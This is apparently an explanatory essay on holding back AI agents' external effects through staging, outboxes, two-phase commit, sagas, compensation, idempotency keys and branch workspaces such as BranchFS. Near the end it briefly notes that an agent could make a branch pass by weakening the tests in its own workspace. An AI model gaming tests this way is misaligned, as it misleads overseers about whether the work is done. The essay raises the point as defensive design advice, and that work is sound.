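# Letting AI agents act while holding back their outside effects: staging, review and compensation

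## Acting and taking effect as two separate decisions

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, which are programs and services that do things like read files, query databases, send mail and move money. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post from April 2026, says an agent differs from a chatbot in that it works in a loop, planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting until it finishes or needs a person. The model itself never runs anything. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model emits a structured request, known as a tool call, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the conversation for the model's next step.

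Many tool calls only look something up. Others have external effects, which are changes that people or systems outside the agent's run can observe. Suppose a customer complains that a shop charged her twice for one order, and an AI support agent takes the case. It edits the order record, refunds $120, emails the customer an explanation, and changes the live billing setting that caused the error. These four effects behave very differently if the agent has made a mistake.

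### One permission or two

In most agent systems, all four would take effect in the same way. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) describes the usual pattern, in which the software around the model checks or approves each request, runs it directly against the real system, and loads the result into the agent's memory. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis et al., 2026) similarly observes that orchestrators, the programs that sequence an agent's steps, commonly treat a tool call's effect as settled once the call returns. So whoever lets the agent use the refund tool also releases the money, because the refund is already under way by the time the tool reports success.

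Finer permission settings don't separate the decision to act from the decision to let the action take effect. Anthropic's applications let a user mark each kind of action as always allowed, needing approval, or blocked, so an agent can read a calendar freely but has to ask before it sends an invitation. This is a sensible control, but a user who approves the invitation approves both running the tool and delivering the invitation to somebody's inbox, because in such a system these are one event.

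The alternative is to decide separately whether the agent can act and whether its actions take effect. The agent works in a contained run, an execution in which its changes go to a private copy and software controls its routes to the outside. When it calls the email tool, the system stages the message, which means recording it in full (recipient, text and attachments) without sending it. The staged message waits in an outbox, a durable list of external effects awaiting release, until a person or a program decides what to do with it. Promotion is the step that makes a staged change or effect real, known in databases as a commit.

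Salas (2026) writes in *Authority at Commit Time* that "proposals are not effects." In Salas's design, an agent may compute for hours from an old snapshot of the world, but only a separate service can turn its output into an effect. *Faramesh* (2026) divides the process into proposal, authorization and execution, and lets the agent explore freely only while it is proposing.

This scheme works only if the agent has no other way to cause outside effects. If it has a staged email tool and also a command line with the shop's mail password, it can still send mail. Every route to an outside effect must therefore pass through the mechanism that holds it. This condition is called complete mediation, and Salas treats it as a precondition of the whole scheme. Once an effect has bypassed the mechanism, later ledger entries can record it or compensate for it, but they "cannot make the original effect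 unhappen".

Some routes that look harmless also need control. Salas counts sending data across a trust boundary as an effect in itself if the disclosure is irreversible, even when the data leaves in a search request or a nominally read-only call. For example, a support agent that pastes a customer's name and address into an outside lookup service has disclosed them, even though it hasn't changed any records.

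A sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, protects the machine around it. But Chen and colleagues point out that it doesn't define which of its outputs to promote or which effects to release. Someone still has to supply that rule, and doing so is most of the design work.

### Undoing and making up for

Things can go wrong after promotion as well, and there are two quite different remedies. Rollback restores the earlier state exactly, as if the change had not happened. *Revisable by Design* (2026) gives the condition as a formula. An action $a$ is reversible if it has an inverse $a^{-1}$ such that

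$$exec(a^{-1}) \circ exec(a) \equiv id,$$

that is, carrying out the action and then its inverse amounts to doing nothing. Compensation is a new action that counteracts an effect already released. It leaves the world in an acceptable state, though not the original one, and what remains afterwards is the residue: fees, notifications, things people now know, time they have lost.

The distinction is much older than language models. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, sorted the actions of a database system into three kinds. Unprotected actions, such as writing a temporary file, need no undoing. Protected actions, such as ordinary changes to records, are those the system can and must undo if the transaction fails. "Real" actions cannot be undone at all, and Gray's examples are cash dispensers and airplane wings. He proposed correcting a mistake in a committed transaction by running another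 transaction, such as one that pays the difference when someone has been underpaid. He connected this with the bookkeepers' rule of adding a correcting entry and never altering the books. Database researchers later developed sagas, which chain such corrections across long tasks.

By this standard, the support agent's $120 refund is already a compensation, because it counteracts the shop's duplicate charge without erasing the charge or the customer's annoyance. If the agent refunds the wrong person, that refund needs its own compensation.

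Exact restoration asks for more than an undo button. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements:

1. Someone recorded the prior state in full, before the change or in an accessible version history.
2. The party doing the restoring already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's help.
3. No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

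An audit log can meet the recording requirement but fail the other two. An effect is irreversible if neither rollback nor compensation can adequately repair it.

*Revisable by Design* separates the agent's context, which software can always roll back by cutting off the later part, from the state of the environment, which software can roll back only in part. If the support agent is restored to a checkpoint from before the refund, the refund still exists, but the agent no longer has any record of it and may well issue a second one. An idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once, guards against this if the second request carries the same key as the first.

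### Timing and reversibility

Effects vary independently in whether they can wait or must happen at once, and in how reversible they are. Effects that can wait are bufferable. Reversibility has three grades: reversible, reversible at a cost, and irreversible. Mohammadi and colleagues use both properties in *Atomix*, following older work on transactions.

An effect has to happen at once when the tool acts as soon as it is called and has no way to defer, or when the agent can't continue without a real answer from outside. For example, a travel agent program has to confirm that a flight has a seat available before it books a hotel for the same night. If it received a made-up acknowledgement that the reservation was "queued", the rest of the plan would depend on an unconfirmed seat.

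| | Can wait | Must happen at once |
|---|---|---|
| **Reversible** | An edit to a document in a private copy | A refundable hold on a flight |
| **Reversible at a cost** | A purchase order, with a restocking fee on returns | A hotel reservation with a cancellation fee |
| **Irreversible** | An email | Personal details in a query to an outside service |

Whether an action can be staged depends on its timing, and how much staging matters depends on whether the action can be reversed. The email is the best case for staging, because holding it does little harm and sending it wrongly may do damage that can't be repaired. A system can reasonably let the flight hold go through and cancel it later. It can't stage the outside query and still get the answer, and it can't recall the query once sent, so the only useful decision comes before the call.

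Most published schemes classify effects by reversibility but not by timing. Waghmare and Sufi use five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover, and irreversible. The "hard to recover" class covers effects whose recovery needs a human, an outside process or unbounded effort, as well as changes to credentials and access. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) has only two classes. It defines an effect as reversible if the runtime (the software that executes the agent's calls) can restore the object from a recent snapshot without outside coordination, and as irreversible otherwise. This two-way split is easier to enforce, but it seems too coarse for deciding what a person should spend time reviewing, because it puts a hotel booking with a small cancellation fee in the same class as a message to a public channel.

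### Local does not mean reversible

A simpler rule would treat whatever happens on our own machines as reversible and whatever leaves them as irreversible. *Parallax* (2026) comes close to the first half of this rule. It argues that no action within the system's own domain of control is truly irreversible if the system captures enough state before each destructive action. It also concedes that sent emails and calls to third-party services may be irreversible.

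The condition about capturing state first matters a great deal there. Waghmare and Sufi give the example of an agent that closes a browser tab containing an unsaved draft. The text can be lost even though nobody outside saw anything. Even with a good backup, restoring a file can erase whatever a colleague has written in it since the copy was saved.

Local changes also don't always stay local. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that marks an invoice as paid, an edit the application has approved. But a database trigger, a rule that runs automatically when a record changes, adds a notification that nobody approved. The tool call returns success whether or not this happens. The shop's order record could easily have a similar trigger, in which case changing the record would not be just an internal edit.

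The rule also fails in the other direction, since many outside effects, such as the refundable flight hold, are reversible or nearly so. Control is a better guide to reversibility than location. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep state between sessions, note that payments, messages and deleted files often can't be literally undone because the agent doesn't own them. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* also uses control as the criterion, classifying a write to a message queue under the operator's control as reversible and the deletion of a file from a remote store outside the runtime's control as irreversible.

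### Classifying the double charge

| Effect | Can it wait? | If it turns out wrong after release |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the order record | Yes | Reversible, if the old value survives and nothing has acted on the new one |
| Refund $120 | Yes, unless the agent needs the payment provider's real answer | Reversible at a cost |
| Email the customer | Yes | Irreversible |
| Change the live billing setting | Yes, but the fault continues meanwhile | Reversible at a cost, which grows with time |

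The edit to the order record is the easy one to hold back or undo. The database can leave it uncommitted, or the agent can make it in a private copy. Restoring the old value is simple as long as no trigger, report or colleague has used the new one.

Published schemes would classify the refund differently. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, lists completed financial settlements as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi would call the refund "compensable" only if a known further action reaches an accepted state at a bounded, knowable cost, and they warn that having a refund operation doesn't show that all the consequences are bounded. For $120 sent to a known customer, "reversible at a cost" seems right, since the shop can ask for the money back or charge her again. If the $120 had gone to a stranger's account, the shop might never recover it.

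Whether a follow-up message can compensate for a mistaken email depends on what the email said. *Task-State Governance* treats a cancellation message after an erroneous notification as compensation, which is reasonable for a wrong date or amount. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) takes the stricter view that a sent email cannot be unsent. If the email exposed another customer's address, no correction can make the recipient forget it. The system has to decide whether to hold the email before anyone knows which kind of mistake it contains, so it is sensible to be cautious and label the email irreversible.

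The billing setting is the least obvious of the four. It is live, so although the old value can be restored in seconds, every customer billed before then is billed under the wrong rule, and each of those charges needs its own correction. Delay does harm here as well, because the existing fault keeps double-charging people while the fix sits in the outbox.

The order of the two actions also matters, which the table doesn't show. The email tells the customer that the shop has refunded her $120. This is true only if the refund went through, so the refund has to succeed before the email goes out.

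### Three places for the decision

A person or a program can decide whether to accept an effect before each action, before staged changes are promoted, or after the effect occurs. Databases, isolated workspaces, code review, infrastructure tools, payment systems and the agent runtimes built since 2024 differ mainly in when this decision is made.

The familiar permission prompt puts the decision before each action. Much of the existing vocabulary supports decisions made at this point. Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard through which models reach outside tools, lets a tool's publisher attach four yes-or-no hints: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether a repeated call is safe, and whether it reaches an open world of outside entities. The maintainers say the first three mostly help decide whether the software should ask for confirmation before a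 call. No hint covers whether the effect can wait or what reversing it would take. The hints may also be false, since an untrusted server can declare a tool read-only and still delete files with it.

In one variant, the user approves a plan instead of individual actions. Anthropic added Plan Mode to Claude Code, its coding agent, because users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts. The user reviews and approves the whole plan before the agent carries out any of it, so they see the entire task, but only what the agent intends to do.

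Deciding just before promotion means reviewing finished work. Suppose the support agent has staged a refund of $120 and an email that promises $210. Each call would pass a check on its own, and only someone who sees both can spot the error. The review can also account for what has changed in the meantime. Salas's service compares the policies and facts behind a proposal with the current ones, and sends stale work back for a rerun. The drawbacks are that the customer hears nothing until someone decides, and that the agent has done part of its work on placeholder replies.

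The remaining option is to let the effect happen and judge it afterwards. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *GoEx* that people often find it much easier to check an action's outcome than the proposed code or command. Their approach relies on being able to undo an action. Where no undo exists, it uses damage confinement, which limits in advance what the agent can touch, for instance by letting it read email but not send any. Judging the effect afterwards suits the order record well, but it is too late for the email to the customer, which has already been sent.

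Chen and colleagues describe a trade-off in timing. An early decision can stop harm but has little evidence behind it, while a late one can draw on more of what the agent actually did but may come too late to prevent anything. Different actions within a task can be decided at different points. The shop could let the order edit through and check it afterwards, hold the refund and the email to review together, and require an engineer's approval before the agent touches the billing setting at all.

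## Databases: two-phase commit, sagas and the outbox

The shop's database can hold back the edit to the order record because databases have been able to keep changes provisional since the 1970s. They do this with transactions, which are groups of reads and writes that the database treats as one unit. If a transaction commits, all of its changes take effect and survive later failures, and if it aborts, none of them take effect. Say the shop records its refund with two writes, one that marks the order as refunded and one that takes $120 off the shop's balance. If the power fails between them, the database must complete the second write or undo the first, or the books will be wrong. Gray traced the idea to contract law, where the parties can negotiate freely before a signature binds them all at once.

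The database manages this with a log. *Jim Gray at IBM* (Lindsay, 2008) describes Gray's rule of write-ahead logging, which requires the database to write the old and new values to a log on durable storage before it writes the changed record there. A transaction's changes are only proposed until the database appends a commit entry to the log. After a crash, the database reads the log, finishes every transaction that has a commit entry, and restores the old values for every transaction that doesn't.

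Other transactions mustn't see the change until the commit. Suppose a second transaction reads the uncommitted balance and commits a payment based on it. Aborting the first transaction would then require undoing the second, and Gray points out that it is too late for that. Databases usually prevent this with locks, which make other transactions wait for a record until the one using it has finished. Locks are a large part of why a database can roll back exactly, because they enforce the last of Waghmare and Sufi's requirements, that nobody outside has seen or acted on the changed state.

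These mechanisms protect against crashes and conflicts between transactions, but hardly at all against bad decisions. Gray estimated that even with perfect hardware and software, at least one transaction in 100 would fail because of data-entry or authorization errors, and that counts only the errors the system catches. A refund to the wrong customer will still commit if every field is filled in properly.

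### Actions that wait for the commit

The log cannot undo some actions. Gray compares it to the string Theseus unwound in the Labyrinth, which let him retrace his steps but not undo the death of the Minotaur. Gray called such actions "real", and his rule is to defer them until the transaction commits. While the transaction runs, the database only records them in a log of deferred operations. After the commit, the recovery system works through that log and performs them. If the transaction aborts, nothing has happened outside the database.

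A customer withdraws $100 from a cash machine. If the machine hands out the notes and the transaction then aborts, the money is gone and the account shows no withdrawal. If the machine waits for the commit, an abort leaves both the cash and the account unchanged. The notes may still jam after the commit, leaving the account $100 short. Deferral therefore doesn't prevent every error, but it replaces one that the bank may never repair with one that it can repair by crediting the account.

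Real actions can also be compensated for, in a sense. Lindsay's example is a fired missile, for which the compensation could be "debit quantity on hand and send apologies". This corrects the inventory but does not undo the firing.

Deferral works for the cash machine because handing out the notes is its last step, but it doesn't work for a task like the earlier flight booking, where the next step needs the actual result.

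### Two-phase commit

One commit entry is enough when there is one log. If the shop keeps its orders in one database, its money in a second and its stock in a third, the commit has to appear in all three logs or in none of them. Two-phase commit is the classic protocol for this. It adds a coordinator, a program that collects votes from the participating databases and announces the outcome. Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, set out the steps:

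1. Each database does its share of the work. At this point any of them can still abort on its own.
2. One database reports that it is prepared to commit, and the coordinator sends the others a request to prepare.
3. A database that is able to commit saves what it needs to durable storage, enters a "prepared" state and votes yes. One that can't commit aborts.
4. If every vote is yes, the coordinator writes the decision to its own durable storage and sends a commit message to all the databases. If a vote fails to arrive in time, it sends them all an abort message.

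Gray compared this to a wedding, in which the minister collects an "I do" from each party before pronouncing them married. In both cases, a party that has said yes may no longer back out alone. With $N$ participants, the protocol takes $3N - 1$ messages when nothing goes wrong, so the shop's three databases exchange eight.

Two-phase commit can stall between the vote and the announcement. Suppose the money database votes yes and the coordinator then crashes. The money database can't abort, because the coordinator may already have recorded a commit and sent it to the orders database. It can't commit either, because the stock database may have voted no. Checking with the other databases doesn't always resolve this. Gray and Lamport note that if all three have voted yes and none has received the decision, they can't determine what it was.

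So the participants keep their locks while they wait. *Fast Commitment for Geo-Distributed Transactions via Decentralized Co-coordinators* (2023) describes how a blocked participant can't release its locks until the coordinator recovers, which holds up other work. In the shop, one refund with an unknown outcome could block every other refund that touches the same balance record.

Engineers have several ways to make this rare. Three-phase commit adds a round in which every participant acknowledges the decision before anyone acts on it, so the coordinator is no longer the only one that knows it. Most of the non-blocking protocols Gray and Lamport knew of choose a new coordinator when the old one fails, but they knew of none with a complete algorithm and a proof that it met a clearly stated condition. They also complained that a standard textbook didn't explain what a participant should do if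 two programs both claim to be the coordinator. Their own proposal, Paxos Commit, replaces the single coordinator with $2F + 1$ of them and makes progress as long as $F + 1$ are working, so with three coordinators, one can fail. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) takes a more practical approach and often prefers plain two-phase commit, with each participant made up of a group of replicated machines so that it seldom goes down.

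An organisation that owns all the machines seems able to mostly solve the blocking problem by spending money. Changing what a vote means is harder. A yes vote means only that a database is able to commit, not that the refund is a good idea. One could add a human reviewer as another participant whose vote means approval, but the databases that had already voted yes would then hold their locks until the reviewer voted.

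Gray's figures show why that is a bad plan. The transactions he considered lasted a second or two, and the largest banks and airlines had about 100 of them active at once. Long transactions conflict more often. The rate of deadlocks, where two transactions each wait for a lock that the other holds, rises with the square of the number of transactions running at once and with the fourth power of their size. Doubling the size of every transaction would therefore produce about 16 times as many deadlocks. An hour-long agent task that touches records as it goes is close to the worst workload for a database that uses locks.

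### Why the bank won't vote

The X/Open XA specification has given databases and message queues a standard interface for two-phase commit since 1991. Outside services usually offer nothing like it, partly because a service that votes yes must set something aside for as long as another company's coordinator takes to decide. If the bank voted yes and the shop's server then crashed before sending its decision, the bank would have to keep the $120 locked until somebody at the shop restarted the server. Banks have little reason to accept those terms from every merchant that connects to them.

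Under the standard email protocol, a server becomes responsible for delivering a message as soon as it accepts it. The protocol has no state in which the server has agreed to send the message but is waiting for a go-ahead.

Card authorizations and hotel holds come closer to the prepared state in two-phase commit, since they reserve something without yet charging for it. But they normally expire on the provider's schedule, whereas a prepared participant can't withdraw its yes vote, however long it waits for the coordinator's decision. A hold is a useful approximation to a yes vote, but a coordinator that treats it as a real one will eventually lose a room because the hold expired before the commit.

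Richardson (2017) recommends giving up on two-phase commit even between the separate services of a single company, and using sagas instead.

### Sagas

*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses a problem within a single database, where long-lived transactions hold on to resources and delay the short, common ones. It proposes splitting a long transaction into a saga, a sequence of smaller transactions that each commit separately and release their locks, so that other transactions can run in between. The database system guarantees that either all the transactions in the saga complete or compensating transactions run to amend the partial execution.

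Chrysanthis and Ramamritham (1992), in *ACTA*, a formal framework for comparing transaction models, give the exact sequences. Write the steps as $T_1, \ldots, T_n$ and the compensation for step $T_i$ as $C_i$. A saga that succeeds runs

$$T_1,\; T_2,\; \ldots,\; T_n.$$

A saga that aborts after step $k$ has committed runs

$$T_1,\; \ldots,\; T_k,\; C_k,\; C_{k-1},\; \ldots,\; C_1 \qquad (1 \le k < n).$$

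The step that failed needs no compensation, because it is an ordinary transaction that leaves nothing behind when it aborts. The last step needs none either, because the whole saga has committed once $T_n$ commits, so a saga of $n$ steps needs only $n - 1$ compensations. Running the compensations in reverse order makes sense because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If a hotel gave a discount to people holding a particular flight ticket, it would be awkward to cancel the ticket before the hotel booking.

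A compensation doesn't have to restore the old values, and doing so is often a mistake. Suppose a hotel has 10 free rooms, a saga books one, and another guest then books one, which leaves 8. If the saga aborts and its compensation restores the old value of 10, the count omits the other guest's booking. If the compensation adds one room instead, the count is 9, which is correct. Gray described this technique in 1981. When programs only add to and subtract from a value, the system can log the change instead of the old and new values, and the undo can safely run after other people's updates. He added that nobody knew how far the technique would generalize. It doesn't extend to a paragraph of text that two people have rewritten.

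A saga gives up isolation. Each step is visible as soon as it commits, possibly long before anyone knows whether the saga will finish. In the hotel example, a third guest who looked while the count stood at 8 saw one room fewer than there turned out to be. Locks would have made that guest wait, whereas a saga lets the guest see and act on a number at once, even though a later step may undo it.

The guarantee also depends on the compensations working. In Chrysanthis and Ramamritham's axioms, if the saga aborts, the compensation of every committed step must itself commit. This is a fair assumption in a database, where the system can retry a compensation until it succeeds, but an airline can refuse a cancellation. Gray had already faced this problem with an almost identical scheme, built around a travel agent's bookings. Each step returned the name of its compensating transaction and the details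 needed to run it, and the system logged these so that it could still run the compensations after a crash. He wanted users to see the log so that they could tell what had happened and what still needed undoing. If all else failed, the compensation might send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

That fallback is worth keeping for agents, and some of the runtimes built for them, such as SagaLLM, take up the saga directly.

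### A trip without a car

Suppose a program books a trip in three steps: a $400 flight, a $300 hotel, then a rental car. The first two bookings succeed, but the car company has no cars left. The program then cancels the hotel for free and the flight for a $50 fee.

| Step | What happens | Traveller has paid, net |
|---|---|---|
| $T_1$ | Flight booked | $400 |
| $T_2$ | Hotel booked | $700 |
| $T_3$ | No car available | $700 |
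| $C_2$ | Hotel cancelled, $300 back | $400 |
| $C_1$ | Flight cancelled, $350 back | $50 |

The result is consistent. The traveller has no flight, hotel or car, so she isn't stuck with half a trip. The hotel has its room back, the airline has its seat back and $50 in income, and all their records agree on who owes what.

The cancellations, however, haven't restored the earlier state. The traveller's card statement shows $700 in charges and $650 in refunds, so she is $50 poorer, and her inbox has two confirmations and two cancellations. Somebody else may have found the flight full while she was holding the seat, and paid more to fly with another airline. If she tries again tomorrow with a different car company, the $400 fare may have risen to $480. If all three companies had taken part in a two-phase commit, the car company's refusal would have aborted all three bookings before anyone charged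 her.

The traveller might have been happy to keep the flight and the hotel and take the train instead. The saga cancelled both bookings because whoever wrote it treated the car as essential to the trip. Chrysanthis and Ramamritham mention less rigid transaction models, in which only the failure of a "vital" part aborts the whole transaction, or an alternative step can replace one that failed. An agent with some understanding of the traveller's plans could make better choices here than a fixed sequence can, though it would be deciding how to spend her money.

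### Putting the irreversible step late

If the program had tried to book the car first, it would have detected the shortage before buying anything and avoided the $50 fee. Suppose the car is unavailable for one trip in ten and the other bookings always succeed. Booking the flight first then costs an average of $5 per attempted trip in cancellation fees. If the ticket is non-refundable, the average loss is $40. If the program books the car and the hotel first, both with free cancellation, and buys the flight last, it loses no money whichever booking fails.

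The saga's formal structure supports the same conclusion. Only the last step has no compensation, so an action that can't be compensated naturally belongs there. If it came earlier, a later failure would leave the saga unable to keep its guarantee. Any step that has to follow the irreversible one should be one that the system can repeat until it works. The shop could check everything that might fail, issue the refund, and then keep trying to send the email until the mail provider accepts it.

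Ordering the steps doesn't remove every risk. The last seat on the flight may sell while the program is booking the car and the hotel. If a trip needs two non-refundable bookings, no order is safe, because the second may fail after the first has been paid for. The system then needs a hold on at least one of them, or a person willing to take the risk.

### The outbox

After the refund goes through, the shop's program still has to mark the order as refunded in its database and email the customer. The database and the mail provider can't commit together, so a crash can leave one done and the other not. If the program commits the order record first and crashes before calling the mail provider, the customer never gets the email. If it sends the email first and the transaction then aborts, she has an email about a refund that the shop's records don't show.

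The transactional outbox avoids this problem by storing the email in the database before sending it. The program marks the order as refunded and, in the same transaction, adds a row to an outbox table in the same database with the recipient, the text and the status "unsent". Either both writes commit or neither does. A separate program, usually called a relay, looks for unsent rows, passes each message to the mail provider and marks the row as sent. If the relay crashes, the row is still there when it restarts.

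The outbox is essentially Gray's log of deferred operations, kept in an ordinary table. It provides most of what staging needs, but ordinarily no one reviews the messages in it. Committing the transaction authorizes their release, and the relay sends each one as soon as it can. To let a reviewer approve or reject messages, the system has to add a status between "written" and "ready to send". Cordon, a runtime for agents, uses its outbox in roughly this way.

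### Sending twice, acting once

The outbox keeps messages from getting lost, but it can send them twice. Suppose the provider accepts the email from the relay, but the relay crashes before marking the row as sent. When it restarts, the row is still marked "unsent", so the relay sends the email again. If the relay marked the row before sending, a crash in between would lose the email. Both orders can fail because the marking and the sending happen in separate systems, and no single commit covers both. Engineers generally accept the duplicates, since a receiver can recognise a repeated message but has no way of knowing that one was lost.

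Duplicate payments are more serious than duplicate emails because they lose money. The usual defence is an idempotency key, a unique identifier for each request. Suppose the shop also sends its refund requests through the outbox. When the program writes the row for the $120 refund, it stores a key with it, and the relay includes that key in every attempt. The payment provider records each key and the result of the request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the provider returns the earlier result instead of refunding another $120. Gray's system likewise numbered its deferred actions so that it could discard duplicates.

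The provider has to save the identifier and the refund in one transaction of its own. Otherwise, a crash between the two can leave it with no record that it has already paid. It also has to keep identifiers for longer than any sender might keep retrying.

The more common mistake is for the sender to create a new key for each attempt. If the relay did this, the receiver would treat each attempt as a separate refund. A key helps only if it identifies the intended action and stays the same across attempts. People cause the same problem when they press a button again. *Fault Tolerance and Data Consistency Using Distributed Sagas* describes a user whose trip booking fails partway and who may try again, booking every item twice.

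An agent behaves a lot like that user. After a timeout, it may call the refund tool again with the reason worded slightly differently, and software that computes the key from the whole request will treat the second call as a new refund. It seems safer for the runtime to assign the key, based on the task and the order. The order number alone is too broad, because it would block a second, legitimate refund on the same order, such as $15 for late delivery.

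Sagas need these keys for both the original steps and their compensations. If the program that runs the trip crashes halfway through its compensations, it may restart and cancel the hotel a second time, and a hotel system that doesn't check for duplicates might refund another $300. Timeouts are worse, because when the airline doesn't reply to the booking request, it is unclear whether there is a seat to cancel. If the program repeats the request with the same key, the airline either makes the booking now or returns the result of the one it already made, so the program has a record of what it would have to cancel.

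## Isolated workspaces that are kept or thrown away

An agent that repairs the shop's billing program changes database records, but it also edits source files, installs packages and starts other programs. No database transaction covers all of that. A common solution is to give the agent a private workspace, which it can alter freely and which someone later keeps or throws away. But throwing the workspace away undoes everything only if nothing has left it. Engineers working on crash recovery ran into this condition long before AI agents existed.

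### The output commit problem

Long computations often run as several processes (running programs) that send each other messages. Each process regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of its state, and resumes from it after a crash. Suppose process A sends process B a total, then crashes and returns to a checkpoint saved before it sent anything. B now has a total that A has no record of sending, so B must go back too, along with any process that has since received a message from B. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, describe how this "domino effect" can spread until every process is back at the start.

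Rolling back every process works only if all the receivers can go back, and some can't. A printer, for example, can't unprint a character. The survey therefore treats the outside world as a process that never fails and never rolls back. Before sending output to the outside world, a system must make sure it can recover the state that produced the output, whatever crashes later. This is called the output commit problem. Gray's cash machine follows the same rule by paying out only after the commit. The outside world may also be unable to repeat an input, so systems commonly save each input before the program processes it.

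Output commit, like a database commit, guards against crashes but not against bad decisions. An agent's output should therefore also wait until someone has decided to keep the work that produced it.

Some recovery schemes log every unpredictable event and replay the log after a crash. A language model's replies are such events. If the support agent crashes after its email has gone out and the runtime queries the model again, the model may output a different refund from the one in the email. Replaying the recorded replies seems safer.

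### Speculator: running ahead on a guess

Nightingale, Chen and Flinn (2005), in *Speculative Execution in a Distributed File System*, used rollback for speed. When a program opens a file that belongs to a remote server, its own machine often has a copy already, but has to ask the server whether the copy is current. The answer is nearly always yes, and the program waits for it every time. Their system, Speculator, is a modification of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and it lets the program carry on without waiting:

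1. The kernel makes a dormant duplicate of the process, which serves as the checkpoint. For a small process, taking and discarding one costs 52 microseconds.
2. The process runs ahead on the assumption that its copy is current.
3. If the server confirms this, the kernel discards the duplicate.
4. If the server has a newer version, the kernel ends the process. The duplicate takes over its identity and repeats the operation, so to the user the mistaken run never happened.

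Two rules make this safe. Nobody outside may see anything that depends on an unconfirmed guess, and a process inside may see it only if that process will also be rolled back if the guess is wrong. To enforce the second rule, Speculator records which processes and files depend on which guesses. Suppose a process running on a guess writes to a temporary file, and another process then writes to the same file. If the guess is wrong, Speculator undoes both writes and returns both processes to checkpoints, because the second process may have acted on what it saw in the file.

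For the first rule, the kernel queues output to the screen and the network. It delivers the output once all the guesses it depends on have proved correct, and discards it if any of them proves wrong. A message that depends only on an early guess can be sent once that guess is confirmed, even if a later one is still unresolved. Some operations, such as restarting the computer, can't be queued, so the process stops until the kernel has determined whether it may continue.

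Speculator made a standard network file system more than twice as fast on a local network and more than 14 times as fast when each round trip took 30 milliseconds. Holding the output added little delay because the server usually confirmed each guess quickly.

The kernel can handle a guess about anything, as long as some process declares it right or wrong. In principle, a person who has reviewed an agent's work could make that declaration. But a process that has sent a request into the queue can't receive a reply until the queue opens, which might take all afternoon with a human reviewer. Dependencies on the guess would also spread in the meantime. Nightingale and colleagues had trouble with this even over short periods. Creating a file changes the disk's count of free blocks, and under their original rule any process that then used the disk would have become dependent on the guess, so they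 made an exception for such bookkeeping data.

### Branch contexts

A system can avoid most of this tracking if nobody else sees the unfinished work. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) takes this approach for agents that try several solutions at once. Agent frameworks already improvise something similar, but copying a large project for every attempt is slow, and setting edits aside with the version-control program Git misses installed packages and other files that Git doesn't track.

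They propose the branch context, which combines a private view of the files with a group of processes confined to it. Several branches start from one parent workspace, called the frozen origin because it is read-only while they exist. Each branch has its own layer for changes, which starts empty. The first time a process in the branch changes a file, the system copies that file into the branch's layer, and the branch uses that copy from then on. This technique is called copy-on-write. The branch still reads unchanged files from the parent.

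When a branch deletes a file, the system puts a marker in the branch's layer, and a lookup that finds the marker reports that the file doesn't exist. Without the marker, the lookup would find the parent's copy and the file would reappear.

Suppose the agent has three ideas for stopping the shop's double charges. It forks three branches, and a separate attempt runs in each.

| Branch | What its layer contains | Result |
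|---|---|---|
| A | A changed copy of the retry code | Tests fail |
| B | A changed copy of the charging code, and a deletion marker for an obsolete helper file | Tests pass first |
| C | Another changed copy of the charging code, and a new library | Tests still running |

Branch A aborts, and the system deletes its layer, leaving the parent and the other branches unaffected. Branch B then commits. The system first applies B's deletion, which removes the obsolete helper from the parent, then copies in the changed charging code, and finally raises a counter that marks the other branches as out of date. Even if Branch C is about to pass its tests, the system refuses its next file operation, because C started from a version of the project that no longer exists. Wang and Zheng ran a demonstration much like this at the 2026 Open Source Summit, in which three candidate fixes raced and the second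 won.

Branches can also nest. If the idea behind branch B had two variants, B could fork a branch for each, and the winning one would be merged into B. The parent workspace would not change until B itself committed.

Because the first commit wins, the system doesn't have to merge two different versions of the charging code, but this also means that the faster of two passing fixes is chosen. Wang and Zheng's software library offers alternatives, such as running all the candidates and committing the one with the highest score. Each method is only as good as the test or score it uses. If the tests are in the same workspace, an agent can make a branch pass by weakening them. The test files should therefore come from outside the branch, or a person should review the changes before the commit, as happens when a coding agent opens a pull request.

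The frozen origin would be a nuisance during such a review, because nobody could edit the parent workspace until the reviewer had finished. Long-held database locks cause the same problem, but here it would affect only one project folder instead of everybody's refunds. One could give the agent its own copy of the project as the parent, but then someone would have to merge the result with any changes colleagues had made in the meantime.

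### What BranchFS can do now

The file half of the design exists as BranchFS, a program that sits on top of an ordinary file system. Wang and Zheng measured it on a machine with a six-core processor and 8 GB of memory, taking the median of 10 trials. Creating a branch took 292 microseconds for a folder of 100 files and 310 for one of 10,000, and no size they tried took as long as 350. The cost doesn't grow with the folder because a new branch is just an empty layer. Committing and aborting depend on how much has changed:

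| Changed data | Commit | Abort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 KB | 317 microseconds | 315 microseconds |
| 100 KB | 514 microseconds | 365 microseconds |
| 1 MB | 2.1 milliseconds | 0.89 milliseconds |

A call to a language model takes between 100 milliseconds and 10 seconds, so for ordinary source code these delays hardly matter. They could matter for large files, because BranchFS copies the whole file even if the agent changes a single byte. BranchFS also reads files at 19% of normal speed. A faster mode reaches 82%, but according to Wang and Zheng's talk it needs administrator rights, which the rest of BranchFS was designed to avoid.

 

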